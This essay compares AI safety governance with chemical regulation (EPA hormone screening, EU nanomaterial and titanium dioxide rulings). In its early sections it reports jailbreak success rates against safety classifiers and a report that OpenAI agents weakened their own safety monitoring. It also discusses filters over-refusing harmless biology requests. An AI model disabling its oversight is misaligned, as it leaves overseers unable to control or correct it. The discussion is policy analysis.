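The scores are based on written commitments and the researchers' own judgment, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Low scores also partly reflect how young the field is. The researchers calculated that a company could reach 54% just by adopting the best practices already in use among the 12, which suggests that much of the vagueness is avoidable. Some companies have since tightened their procedures. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

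Vague wording is useful when tests are poor because it leaves room for judgment. A company that commits to a precise but badly chosen threshold may have to ignore an obvious danger just below it. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 depended on such judgment. But the same freedom lets a company dismiss an inconvenient result. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so if one company lowers its standard, the others could use that to justify lowering theirs.

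A better arrangement would still leave room for judgment but put the burden of proof on relaxing safeguards. The developer would apply the stricter safeguards by default to any model more capable than its last cleared one, and would need agreement from someone outside the product team to relax them. Congress made a similar change for chemicals in 2016, when it stopped treating a lack of objection from EPA as permission. EPA's backlog shows that this approach can cause delays. If three evaluators had to clear 50 models a year, some models could be obsolete before they were cleared.

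### How well the safeguards work

EPA had no validated test for the hazard of nanotubes, but it could require N100 filters with some confidence because NIOSH certifies respirators using a good test. An N100 filter has to stop at least 99.97% of particles in a standard test that uses one of the hardest sizes to catch. The protection factor is much lower than this rating suggests because masks leak around the face.

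AI developers have no validated test for either. Anthropic's researchers published one of the more thorough attempts in early 2025, a few months before the release of Opus 4. In their automated tests, classifiers reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. The company then invited the public to try to make a demonstration system answer eight forbidden questions. In about a week, four of the 339 participants got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak that worked on every question.

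A 4.4% success rate is less reassuring if the attacker can keep trying. Sixteen independent attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and a company can ban an account after the first few, so the 51% figure shows only that a single-attempt rate can understate the risk. The effort a skilled attacker needs is probably a better measure. By late 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but finding them was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

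Safeguards can also fail because nobody switched them on. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A filter protects only the conversations it covers, so an inspector should check coverage before considering the last few percentage points of accuracy.

Unlike the hazards that respirators guard against, AI agents can weaken the safeguards meant to contain them. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI had that month described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably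 low as of July. METR thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were strong, and unpublished examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. If METR is right, the margin of safety will shrink as models improve unless the safeguards improve as well.

### What caution costs legitimate users

Anthropic's first classifiers were very hard to defeat but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The later version increased refusals of ordinary conversations by only 0.38 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant, and increased the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

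Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which are serious attempts to develop a weapon. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of the rest stops about 38,000 harmless conversations a day. If it catches 95% of the dangerous ones, it blocks about 4,000 harmless conversations for each dangerous one. The filter may still be worth using, since most people it wrongly blocks lose a few minutes, and a single successful attack could kill many people.

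Some users will be affected much more than the average, though, because blocked conversations will be mostly about biology and chemistry. If all 38,000 came from 200,000 conversations on those subjects, the filter would refuse 19% of them, and a vaccine researcher might reasonably conclude that the model was useless. Versions like Mythos are meant for such people, but an established institute will find it easier to get through an application than a graduate student or a small laboratory in a poor country. For the student or the small laboratory, a safeguard that barely affects the average user can work much like a ban.

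## Getting a test developed and accepted

Interim conditions burden legitimate users until someone develops a test good enough to replace them, which can take decades. In August 1996 Congress told EPA to screen pesticides for effects on hormones, and the agency issued its first test orders in October 2009. In 2026 most pesticides on the American market had still not gone through the screening.

### A duty tied to validated tests

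The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 gave EPA three years to start a screening programme. According to EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program (EDSP); Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), the agency had to use "appropriate validated test systems and other scientifically relevant information" to find out whether a substance might act in people like natural oestrogen. It also had to provide for the testing of all pesticide chemicals. Congress had good reason to require validated tests, since a manufacturer could lose its product because of a positive result. But the law set a date for the programme and made no provision for what EPA should do if the tests weren't ready by then.

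An advisory committee designed what became the Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program. Its members came from industry, government, universities and campaign groups, and they recommended much more than the law required. They wanted EPA to look for effects on androgens (male sex hormones) and the thyroid as well as oestrogen, in wildlife as well as people, and from other chemicals as well as pesticides. They first counted 87,000 chemicals to screen, then removed polymers whose molecules are too large to affect hormones, which left 62,000. EPA adopted their main recommendations in 1998.

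The programme has two tiers. Tier 1 consists of 11 assays, five on cells or tissues and six on live animals, that show whether a chemical can interact with the oestrogen, androgen or thyroid system. EPA warns that a positive Tier 1 result does not establish that the chemical is an endocrine disruptor. For instance, the chemical may bind to a receptor in a dish but break down in the liver before it reaches one in the body. Tier 2 uses longer studies on rats, birds, fish, amphibians and small crustaceans to determine whether the chemical does harm and at what dose. If these studies find no harm, their results override a positive result from Tier 1.

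### Thirteen years to the first order

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued EPA in August 1999 for missing the deadline. EPA maintains that it met the deadline because it had begun implementing the programme by then. Under that interpretation, it could have complied without ordering a test. In January 2001 the agency settled the case by promising to use its best efforts to validate nearly all of Tier 1 by the end of 2003 and to start Tier 2 testing a year later. It finished validating Tier 1 in October 2009, almost six years late.

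The EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, looked into the delay. Its report, *EPA’s Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Should Establish Management Controls to Ensure More* (2011), found that staff had allowed at most one year each for prevalidation and the main study. One manager said the programme did not understand how complex and slow the work would be until years after signing the settlement. EPA also had trouble hiring contractors, and some of those it hired could not do the work.

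Validating the assay for binding to the oestrogen receptor took much longer than EPA expected. The agency first hoped to use existing data, but an expert panel found these insufficient, so in August 2002 it started a trial in several laboratories. In May 2003 it expected to finish within 17 months, by October 2004, but the work took 71 months. EPA postponed the completion date in nine of its next eleven progress reports, by one to twelve months each time. The reasons it gave included equipment failures, contract problems and laboratories that could not produce reasonable results.

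The laboratories' trouble getting the assay to work is a point in favour of the validation requirement. If EPA had ordered testing in 2003, whether a chemical was flagged or cleared could have depended on which laboratory the company hired. The EPA Office of Inspector General accepted that the task was difficult and mostly criticised how EPA had managed it. The agency had no overall plan and kept extending missed forecasts by a few months. Fourteen years after the law passed, the programme had not determined whether any chemical was even a potential endocrine disruptor.

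Once the Tier 1 assays were ready, EPA sent out 758 orders covering 67 pesticide chemicals between October 2009 and February 2010. Companies that chose to produce new data had two years to do so. Fifteen chemicals then dropped out because their registrations ended or production stopped, which left 52. Some companies may have given up a minor product rather than pay for 11 assays, although they withdraw pesticides for other reasons too.

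### Eighteen pesticides and no wildlife tests

In June 2015 EPA published results for the 52 chemicals and recommended 18 of them for Tier 2. For 17 of the 18, its scientists wanted studies on wildlife. EPA's *Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Timeline* (2024) shows that the agency finalised guidelines for three such studies in August 2015, on quail, amphibian larvae and medaka, a small fish. EPA then had most of the tests it needed.

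By early 2021, EPA had not ordered any of the wildlife studies, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA's Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Has Made Limited Progress in Assessing Pesticides* (2021). The report's text mentions orders for human health studies on two pesticides, but one of its tables shows no Tier 2 orders at all. EPA had received no human health data for either pesticide.

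EPA made less progress on a second list of chemicals. In 2009 a House committee told the agency to publish the list by October 2010 and to issue 25 test orders a year from it. EPA published the final list, with 109 chemicals, in June 2013. By February 2021 it had issued no test orders for them.

Staff and managers told the inspectors that the programme's former leaders had given it little support or direction. One employee described an instruction to treat the programme as if it had lost its budget, although Congress was still funding it. In the 2021 fiscal year it had $7.5 million, enough to support at least seven full-time staff, but had only about four.

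The office reanalyzed the Tier 1 results instead of ordering the wildlife studies, using a new method that neither the public nor the agency's scientific advisers had reviewed. Its draft concluded that no wildlife studies were necessary. The office re-examined only the 17 pesticides it had recommended for wildlife testing, not the other 35 chemicals. The review could therefore remove false positives but not find false negatives, so it could only reduce the number of tests. The new method may have been better science, and EPA could have shown this by applying it to all 52 chemicals.

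### Automated assays and computer models

The original plan was also far too slow. EPA took 68 months from its first orders to reach conclusions on 52 chemicals. At that rate, the remaining 1,260 or so pesticides would take nearly 140 years, and the 10,000 chemicals that EPA now considers within the programme's scope would take more than 1,000 years.

In 2012 the agency therefore began moving towards automated assays, in which robots expose cells or proteins to many chemicals at once, and computer models that combine the results. Its oestrogen model uses 18 assays that measure different steps between a chemical binding to the receptor and the cell responding. A chemical that mimics oestrogen should produce a signal at most of these steps, so one that produces a signal in only a single assay is probably interfering with that assay, for example by glowing at the wavelength the machine reads.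 The model gives each chemical a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is the activity of the natural hormone. EPA scientists reported in 2015 that the model classified between 86% and 93% of reference chemicals correctly.

By then EPA had oestrogen results for more than 1,800 chemicals, about 35 times as many as had gone through Tier 1. In January 2023 it accepted the oestrogen model as a substitute for three of the 11 Tier 1 assays, and a similar androgen model as a substitute for a fourth.

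Neither model covers the thyroid. EPA has based most of its safety limits for the insecticide fipronil on thyroid effects, yet it puts the chemical in its lowest priority group for further oestrogen and androgen data because the two receptor models found no activity. That grouping is correct for oestrogen and androgen, and ordinary animal studies had already revealed the thyroid effects. But a chemical with the same effects and no such studies would appear harmless. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on EDSP Near Term Strategies for Implementation* (2024), from a group of former EPA staff, expects thyroid effects to get less attention until better methods exist.

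The prospect of cheaper tests also gave EPA a reason to delay using the ones it had. The agency says it had not completed its decisions partly because it was concentrating on faster screening. That was a fair reason to hold back orders for the second list, since the models might soon replace several of the assays. But it did not justify delay on the 18 pesticides from the first list, which were awaiting Tier 2 testing, because the models replace only Tier 1 assays.

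### Regulation by another route

From August 1999 to September 2009, while the screening programme was still validating its assays, EPA reviewed 1,095 pesticides and regulated 79 of them (about 7%) on the basis of endocrine effects. The screening programme played no part in those 79 decisions.

EPA has regulated hormonal effects under ordinary pesticide law. Manufacturers must submit animal studies that record, among other things, fertility, sexual maturation and the weight of hormone-producing organs. If the effect that appears at the lowest dose is hormonal, EPA can set its limits to prevent that effect without first showing which receptor the chemical acts on.

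The two systems overlapped even further. In 1998 EPA updated its guideline for a reproduction study over two generations of rats, and it soon required the study for all new conventional pesticides. Tier 2 would have used the same updated study to look for oestrogen and androgen effects in people. EPA therefore received results from the definitive test for years while it struggled to validate the preliminary ones, but it rarely explained how those results answered Congress's question. When it finally checked, EPA found that it already had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for 86 of 403 conventional pesticides.

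The 79 cases are good evidence that a regulator can act on hormonal harm without a validated screening test. But they give little indication of how many harmful pesticides EPA missed, because many older products had never gone through the updated study, and a study on rats may not show how a chemical affects frogs.

### The 2024 settlement and the position in 2026

Farmworker and environmental groups sued in December 2022. The following October EPA published a plan to rebuild the programme, which put human health before wildlife and relied on existing data where possible. EPA (2023) sorted the 317 conventional pesticides without adequate data into three groups:

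| Group | Pesticides | Result from the receptor models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Active |
| 2 | 126 | Not tested |
| 3 | 161 | Inactive |

Of the 191 pesticides with a result, 30 (16%) were active. If the untested ones are similar, about 20 would be active. Running the models on Group 2 therefore looks like a low-effort way to find the next pesticides to investigate.

EPA had planned to request data on the 30 pesticides in Group 1 in spring 2024, starting with only these because it feared overwhelming the testing laboratories. EPA (2025) reports that it sent requests for 24 of them between late September and late November. It reached a final settlement with the groups on December 12, 2024. Center for Food Safety's *Victory! EPA Ends Decades of Inaction on Assessing Endocrine-Disrupting Harms of Pesticides* (2024), one plaintiff's account of the proposed terms, says that EPA will complete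 assessments of 86 pesticides within ten years. EPA already had adequate oestrogen and androgen data for the same number of pesticides, so much of the promised work may be deciding on studies it holds.

Progress since then has been modest. EPA's *Status of Endocrine Disruptor Screening Program Priority Group 2 and 3 Chemicals* lists one data request made by March 31, 2026, for the fungicide tolclofos-methyl. EPA had found sufficient data for three other pesticides in these groups and exempted two. The low count is consistent with the agency's original plan to handle Groups 2 and 3 through its scheduled reviews, which occur every 15 years, but it also shows that the work will take a long time.

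Funding is also uncertain. In April the White House proposed cutting EPA's 2027 budget by 52%, to $4.2 billion (Bloomberg Government, *EPA Budget Would Be Cut in Half With Trump’s 2027 Proposal*, 2026). The administration favours computer models and cell tests. EPA is developing such methods for endocrine disruptors, according to *Tracking the Trump administration’s favors to the pesticide industry*, a record kept by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know. Cheaper tests would help if the agency keeps enough staff to interpret the results.

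### Why it took so long

People have blamed the demand for validation, weak management and a lack of political support. The timing helps to separate these explanations.

| Period | Validated tests | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2009 | Tier 1 incomplete | Ordered no tests |
| 2009 to 2015 | Tier 1 | Screened 52 chemicals, sent no orders for the second list |
| 2015 to 2021 | Tier 1 and most of Tier 2 | Ordered no wildlife studies |
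| 2021 to March 2026 | The same, plus two computer models | Requested data on at least 25 pesticides |

Validation probably explains most of the first period, though better planning would have shortened it. It can't explain the years after 2015. If missing tests had been the main obstacle, EPA should have sped up once it had them, but it slowed down.

EPA attributes part of the delay to the first Trump administration, whose leaders gave staff little support and whose budgets repeatedly proposed to end the programme's funding. Staff told the inspectors much the same. But EPA said this in January 2025, in the last weeks of the Biden presidency, when it had an obvious interest in blaming the previous administration. EPA had also published the second list in June 2013 and issued no test orders for it by the time Trump took office in 2017, so the programme had already stalled before political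 hostility made things worse.

The former staff at the Environmental Protection Network offer a more sympathetic explanation, that choosing chemicals, issuing requests and reviewing the data took more resources than were available. This fits the second and third periods reasonably well, but it is hard to reconcile with the programme employing about four people when it had the budget for seven.

The law's design let all these failings persist. Pesticides stayed on sale while EPA worked on its tests, so manufacturers lost nothing from delay and the agency lost very little. In the same 1996 Act, Congress wrote a rule with the opposite effect, telling EPA to add a tenfold safety margin to protect children from pesticides in food unless reliable data supported a smaller one. A similar margin for pesticides without hormone data would have given manufacturers a reason to want the tests finished.

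### Nanomaterials, where the duty came first

On January 1, 2020, the EU began to require specific data on the nanoforms of chemicals registered under REACH, although scientists had not yet agreed on methods for producing all the data.

International work on test methods began in 2006, when the OECD set up a working party to find out which of its test guidelines suited nanomaterials. A new guideline usually starts with a proposal from a member country, which has to find laboratories and money for the supporting studies. Officials from all the member countries must agree on the final text, so a single government can hold it up.

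European governments paid for much of the science. NANoREG, a project with almost 90 partners, tested and adapted methods for regulators to use, and a companion project, ProSafe, evaluated more than 1,000 published papers. ProSafe (2017) concluded that after 15 years of heavy investment in nanosafety research, it was still difficult or impossible to say clearly what risk most nanomaterials posed under existing rules.

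ProSafe mainly blamed research that pursued scientific questions without producing the standardised, repeatable data regulators need. The materials also caused problems, because newly made particles may behave differently once they are part of a coating or have stuck to organic matter in a river. NANoREG produced new methods, but they ranged from proofs of concept to validated tests. ProSafe estimated that adapting tests and laws to each new generation of materials takes at least ten years.

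In *Nanomaterials in the European chemicals legislation*, Nielsen, Baun and colleagues (2021) assessed how many of the methods existed when the requirements took effect. For each requirement on physical and chemical properties and on environmental effects, they searched official catalogues and the scientific literature and recorded the status of the best method they found. They judged that methods supported 80% of the requirements, but only a little over 40% of the criteria that let a company skip a requirement. Without an accepted way to show that it qualifies for an exemption, a company may have to run a study, which can be expensive.

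The 80% figure is generous because it includes guidelines that the OECD had not yet finished and methods that scientists commonly use but no standards body has adopted. Nielsen and colleagues counted the rate at which a nanomaterial dissolves as covered because a guideline was in development. Lawyers still described an OECD guideline on dissolution as new in 2026. Even the OECD guideline for measuring particle size, the property that defines a nanomaterial, came out only in 2022. The review did not cover human health, and it found no adequate methods for several environmental questions, such as how nanomaterials degrade and whether they can cross biological membranes.

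Cefic, which represents the European chemical industry, wanted regulators to waive each requirement until a method for it existed. Two environmental groups wanted the European Chemicals Agency to keep nanomaterials off the market unless companies supplied a minimum set of data. They also doubted that a lack of guidance explained why so few companies had registered. The agency adopted a temporary approach for effects without an agreed test, but said that a lack of methods should not delay registration.

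Experts at the German and Dutch environment and health agencies suggested applying an extra safety factor until standard tests and guidance were available. This seems the best of the proposals because companies would gain from getting a method accepted, whereas under Cefic's waiver they would gain from the lack of an accepted method.

The early deadline did not produce good data immediately. Registrations fell far short of what the agency expected, and in the first months no company proposed the longer studies that the new rules require at high tonnages. Still, within a year the EU had some data and a list of the methods it lacked, while EPA, which waited for its tests, had no screening data for more than 13 years.

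### Why so little money goes into validation

A validated test is useful to everyone, including those who did not pay for it. Suppose validating a test costs €3 million and would save each of 30 companies €200,000 in repeated studies and arguments with regulators. Together they would save €6 million, but no single company has a reason to spend €3 million to save €200,000. Some would rather not have the test, because it might show that their product is harmful.

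Scientists have little reason to do validation work. Running someone else's protocol in another laboratory rarely leads to a prominent paper, and grants for nanosafety or endocrine research mostly go to other work. Between 2004 and 2009, EPA's research office received $64 million for research on endocrine disruptors and budgeted $14.6 million of it (23%) to support screening and testing.

A levy on manufacturers could fund test development, and the sums would be modest. EPA's screening programme received $86.6 million over its first 11 fiscal years, or $7.9 million a year. That is about $8,800 a year for each of the 890 pesticides on the American market in 1999, or about $6,000 for each of the 1,315 on the market in 2020. A flat fee would be unfair to small producers, so it would make sense to charge in proportion to sales. Companies that pay for a test shouldn't decide what counts as failing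 it, so the agency would have to choose the laboratories and set the cut-offs itself.

A levy suits the late stages, when a promising method needs trials in several laboratories. Taxpayers are the more natural source of money earlier on, when nobody knows whether a method will work. ProSafe recommended that public funders specify the materials and methods a project must use and make data sharing a condition of the grant. That would cost little and make research already under way more useful for validation.

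### Late standards and the EU's AI Act

The EU has been more cautious with AI than it was with nanomaterials. Its AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to show that the systems are accurate and robust and that people can oversee them. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

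Late standards were a large part of the reason. The Act describes its goals in general terms and leaves European standards bodies to work out how to measure qualities such as robustness. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committees fell well behind. Companies could in principle have complied without them, as nanomaterial producers had to, but would have been guessing what an inspector would accept.

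In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until some months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, or until the two later dates at the latest. The final amendment sets the dates without that condition. This is better, because a company on the drafting committee has a reason to work slowly if its duties start only when the standards are ready. But the EU has now moved the deadline once, and companies may reasonably wonder whether it will do so again. The amendment also added no equivalent of an extra safety factor for the months before the duties begin.

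### Government institutes and outside assessors

The standards for high-risk systems will not establish how to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Governments have set up institutes that do some of that work. Britain gave the task force that became its AI Security Institute an initial £100 million in 2023, more than EPA's screening programme received in its first 11 years. The institute gives away the software it uses to run evaluations, the kind of public good that companies tend to underfund. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department.

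In November 2024 the British, American and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download its weights, so each institute could test an identical copy, an advantage that nanomaterial laboratories lack. The exercise covered general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. A similar trial on dangerous capabilities, in which the institutes didn't know which model they were testing, would be a step towards validation. But the institutes depend on developers for access to the most capable models.

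Developers have recently given private assessors more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

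These arrangements could help validate evaluations as well as check particular models. METR works with both companies, so it could run the same protocol on both companies' models. Two of OpenAI's four assessors could test the same model separately and only then compare scores, which would give a first estimate of how much a result depends on the tester. Such a comparison would need the developer's consent if it fell outside the agreed scope.

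Limits on publication hinder validation more than they hinder ordinary oversight. A reader can accept METR's overall judgment of a company without seeing every example behind it, but reviewers validating a test need the failed runs and raw answers, which are what a developer is most likely to call confidential. Unpublished examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, for instance, and outsiders cannot check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. To get around this, a second assessor or a government institute could examine the full record and publish only whether it agrees.

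The developers also decide which assessors to admit. A levy would at least make assessors less dependent on developers' goodwill for money. A 0.05% levy on a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, more than EPA spent annually validating its hormone tests.

OpenAI's right to ask for delays matters because models go out of date quickly. Anthropic released three versions of its Mythos model between June and November 2026. At that pace, a report delayed by three months may describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

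## Ruling on contested results and defending the decision in court

An agency often has to rule on a product while the studies still disagree, and a company that loses can ask a court to overturn the ruling. Judges check what the law required the agency to prove and whether its reasoning is consistent, but they do not redo the science. For example, the EU banned the white pigment titanium dioxide from food because its experts could no longer call it safe, but EU courts struck down a cancer warning on the powder because other experts had overlooked something in a study of rats.

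### Weighing studies that conflict

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, uses a procedure called *weight of evidence*. Its scientists sort studies into lines of evidence, such as experiments on cells or on animals. They judge how reliable and relevant each line is and how well the results agree before combining the evidence. Counting positive and negative studies would give careless and careful experiments equal weight.

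Counting positive studies is also misleading when they share a flaw. Suppose experts give a suspected hazard a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. Three laboratories then report positive results, each three times as likely if the hazard is real as if it isn't. If the studies are independent, the odds rise to 27 to 9, a 75% chance. But if all three laboratories prepared their samples in the same unrealistic way, the second and third results may add nothing, in which case the chance rises only to 25%. A good negative study that halves the odds would lower these figures to 60% and 14%.

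The agency's next step should depend on the burden of proof. If a seller must show that the chance of harm is below 1%, the product comes off the market whether the estimate is 60% or 14%. If the agency must show that harm is more likely than not, it can act at 60% but not at 14%. Statutes rarely give a number, so an agency should explain the standard it is applying before it describes the evidence. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether two agencies disagree about the facts or are applying different laws.

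### Titanium dioxide in food

Manufacturers used titanium dioxide, labelled E171, to whiten sweets, icing and chewing gum. In 2019 EFSA recommended keeping it on the market with tighter limits on particles under 100 nanometres. France banned it anyway from January 2020, according to IFST's *EFSA updated scientific opinion on Titanium dioxide (E171)*, a summary by a British professional body for food scientists. EFSA then reviewed the additive again under newer guidance on nanoparticles, which led it to consider many more studies.

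The main question was *genotoxicity*, meaning damage to genetic material, which can lead to cancer. EFSA's panel found that titanium dioxide particles could break DNA strands and damage chromosomes, but did not find that they caused gene mutations (ChemistryViews, *Titanium Dioxide No Longer Considered Safe as a Food Additive*). According to *Safety assessment of titanium dioxide (E171) as a food additive* (Younes, Aquilina and colleagues, 2021), the panel could not identify a particle size at which the damage stopped or tell whether there was a harmless dose, and nobody had run a suitable cancer study on the nanoparticles.

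EFSA's public explainer, *Titanium dioxide*, states that the agency could not rule out a concern for genotoxicity and no longer considered the additive safe. The EU banned it in early 2022 and gave manufacturers six months to stop using it.

Other agencies disagreed. In 2022 Health Canada found no conclusive evidence of a concern for human health. It gave less weight to studies that used particles unlike those in food, or that broke up clumps of particles before feeding them to animals. In 2023 the World Health Organization and the UN food agency's joint expert committee on additives saw no need for a numerical limit on intake.

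This disagreement is partly scientific, because the experts gave different weight to studies of very small particles, and partly legal. Under EU law, an additive can stay on the approved list only if it raises no safety concern and meets a reasonable technological need. EFSA therefore did not have to show that anyone eating white icing was likely to get cancer, and its opinion is weak evidence of such a risk.

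"Could not be ruled out" would be a poor reason for a ban if it meant only that research was incomplete, because research is always incomplete. But here the panel had positive findings of DNA damage. The ban also had little downside, as the European Parliament had argued that titanium dioxide's purpose in food was only cosmetic. The EU let the additive stay in medicines for the time being to avoid shortages, because companies would have had to reformulate tens of thousands of products.

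### The cancer warning on titanium dioxide powder

The dispute in court was about inhaling titanium dioxide powder. In 2016 ANSES, the French agency, proposed classifying titanium dioxide as a presumed human carcinogen by inhalation. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency preferred the weaker category of *suspected* carcinogen, and the European Commission adopted that category in 2019 for powders containing at least 1% of particles 10 micrometres or less across.

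The decisive study was a 1995 experiment by Heinrich and colleagues. Rats breathed air containing about 10 milligrams of nanoscale titanium dioxide per cubic metre for up to two years. Of 100 exposed rats, 32 developed lung tumours, compared with 1 of 217 that breathed clean air. Mice in the same experiment showed no such increase.

Chance cannot explain a difference that large, so the argument was about its cause. Cells called macrophages swallow dust and carry it out of the lungs. A common rule of thumb is that they slow down once particles fill about 6% of their volume and stop at about 60%. Almost any insoluble dust can then build up, inflame the lung and eventually cause tumours in rats. Such tumours are weak evidence of the risk to a worker who breathes much less dust.

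To check for this overload, the committee had to convert the mass of dust in the rats' lungs into a volume, and it used the density of solid titanium dioxide, a little over 4 grams per cubic centimetre. But the particles form clumps with gaps between them, so the same mass takes up more room. Suppose the solid density gives 40% of the macrophages' volume. If half of each clump is empty space, the true figure is 80%, which puts the study above the limit instead of below it.

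In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. It found a *manifest error of assessment*, the EU courts' term for a mistake serious enough to make an expert judgment untenable, because the committee had not taken the clumps' lower density into account. France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the judges had exceeded the permissible limits of review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, an adviser to the Court of Justice, recommended that it reverse the annulment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*).

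The Court of Justice partly agreed with the appeal but dismissed it on August 1, 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself which density was appropriate, because that required a scientific assessment. But it was entitled to find that the committee had failed to consider all the relevant factors when it assessed the study.

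The campaign group foodwatch, in *EU court overturns titanium dioxide classification*, called the result contradictory and expected it to encourage more challenges from industry. The legal scholar Antoine Bailleux thinks the Court relied on conceptual distinctions to avoid a real review for manifest error. The two halves of the judgment are compatible, because someone can see that gaps affect volume without knowing the right density. But foodwatch's concern about future cases is reasonable, because a company with good lawyers and toxicologists can usually find something that a long scientific opinion failed to discuss.

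The committee could have protected itself fairly easily by calculating the overload with both densities. If the overload was acceptable either way, the choice of density would not have mattered. If it was acceptable with only one of them, the committee could have explained why it still relied on the study, and a court would have had much more trouble calling the choice an oversight. Neither judgment established that the dust is harmless.

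The General Court had also held the classification unlawful because a substance must have the *intrinsic* property of causing cancer, whereas titanium dioxide appeared to cause it only as particles of a certain size and in large amounts. The Court of Justice did not need to rule on this point, so it remains open. If later judges read "intrinsic" strictly, regulators may find it hard to classify any nanomaterial that is dangerous because of its size or shape.

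### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make hard plastics and the coatings inside food cans. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary tolerable daily intake of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it cut that intake by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 nanograms.

The main reason was a study of mice in which exposure before and after birth raised the proportion of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell that contributes to inflammation. EFSA calculated that the effect corresponded to a human dose of 8.2 nanograms per kilogram a day. It divided this by 2.5 for differences between mice and people, by 10 for differences among people, and by 2 because other harmful effects might begin at lower doses:

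8.2 ÷ (2.5 × 10 × 2) ≈ 0.16, which EFSA rounded to 0.2

EFSA also estimated a 57% to 73% chance that some other effect began below 8.2 nanograms, and used that estimate to justify the last factor. Critics can dispute a stated probability much more easily than an agency's claim that it has been "conservative".

The European Medicines Agency and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) both objected, arguing mainly that nobody had shown that the change in the mice's immune cells led to disease, in mice or in people. BfR calculated its own limit, a thousand times higher than EFSA's.

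| | Limit per kilogram a day | For a 70-kilogram adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA, 2015 | 4,000 nanograms | 280 micrograms |
| BfR, 2023 | 200 nanograms | 14 micrograms |
| EFSA, 2023 | 0.2 nanograms | 0.014 micrograms |

EU food law sensibly requires EFSA and any other official body with which it has a serious disagreement they cannot resolve to publish a joint document setting out the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA did this with both agencies. The documents did not settle the argument, but they showed the Commission that it was mostly about which effects count as harm, a question that repeating the mouse study would not answer.

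In December 2024 the Commission banned bisphenol A in most materials that touch food, with transition periods of 18 months for most products and three years for some. Unlike a numerical standard, a ban does not depend on the exact limit. EFSA estimated in 2015 that the most exposed infants and toddlers took in nearly 900 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day, more than four times BfR's limit and thousands of times EFSA's. Exposure has probably fallen since then, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that when experts disagree, regulators can defend a decision by checking whether the critics' own figures would also support it.

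### How much evidence EU courts require

The leading EU judgment on precaution concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned this use in 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people and make related medicines ineffective. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, sued. It had a strong argument because the EU's own scientific committee on animal feed had advised that there was no immediate risk to public health.

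In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court upheld the ban. It held that the EU could act before scientists had fully demonstrated a risk, but only if the available data adequately supported it and the risk was not "purely hypothetical". In this case, scientists had found resistant bacteria in animals and people and understood how resistance could spread, although they had not shown how often it spread through meat. The court also held that the EU could reject its committee's conclusion if it gave reasons of a comparable scientific standard.

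In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021), the court applied the precautionary principle to a hazard whose standard tests were out of date. In 2013 the Commission had restricted three *neonicotinoids*, insecticides that spread through a plant and into its pollen and nectar. The standard tests mostly measured the dose that quickly killed an adult honeybee. They did not cover much of what worried scientists, such as long exposure to low doses and effects on larvae or wild bees. EFSA had identified high risks from some uses and large gaps in the data on others, but did not publish its new guidance on testing bees until after the restriction.

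Bayer lost in both courts. The judges accepted that the Commission had to show that the insecticides no longer met the conditions for approval, but held that solid evidence raising reasonable doubt about their safety was enough. The Commission also did not have to wait just because studies then under way might change its conclusions. This is probably the most helpful point in the case law for a hazard without a validated test, since a company can almost always point to a study in progress.

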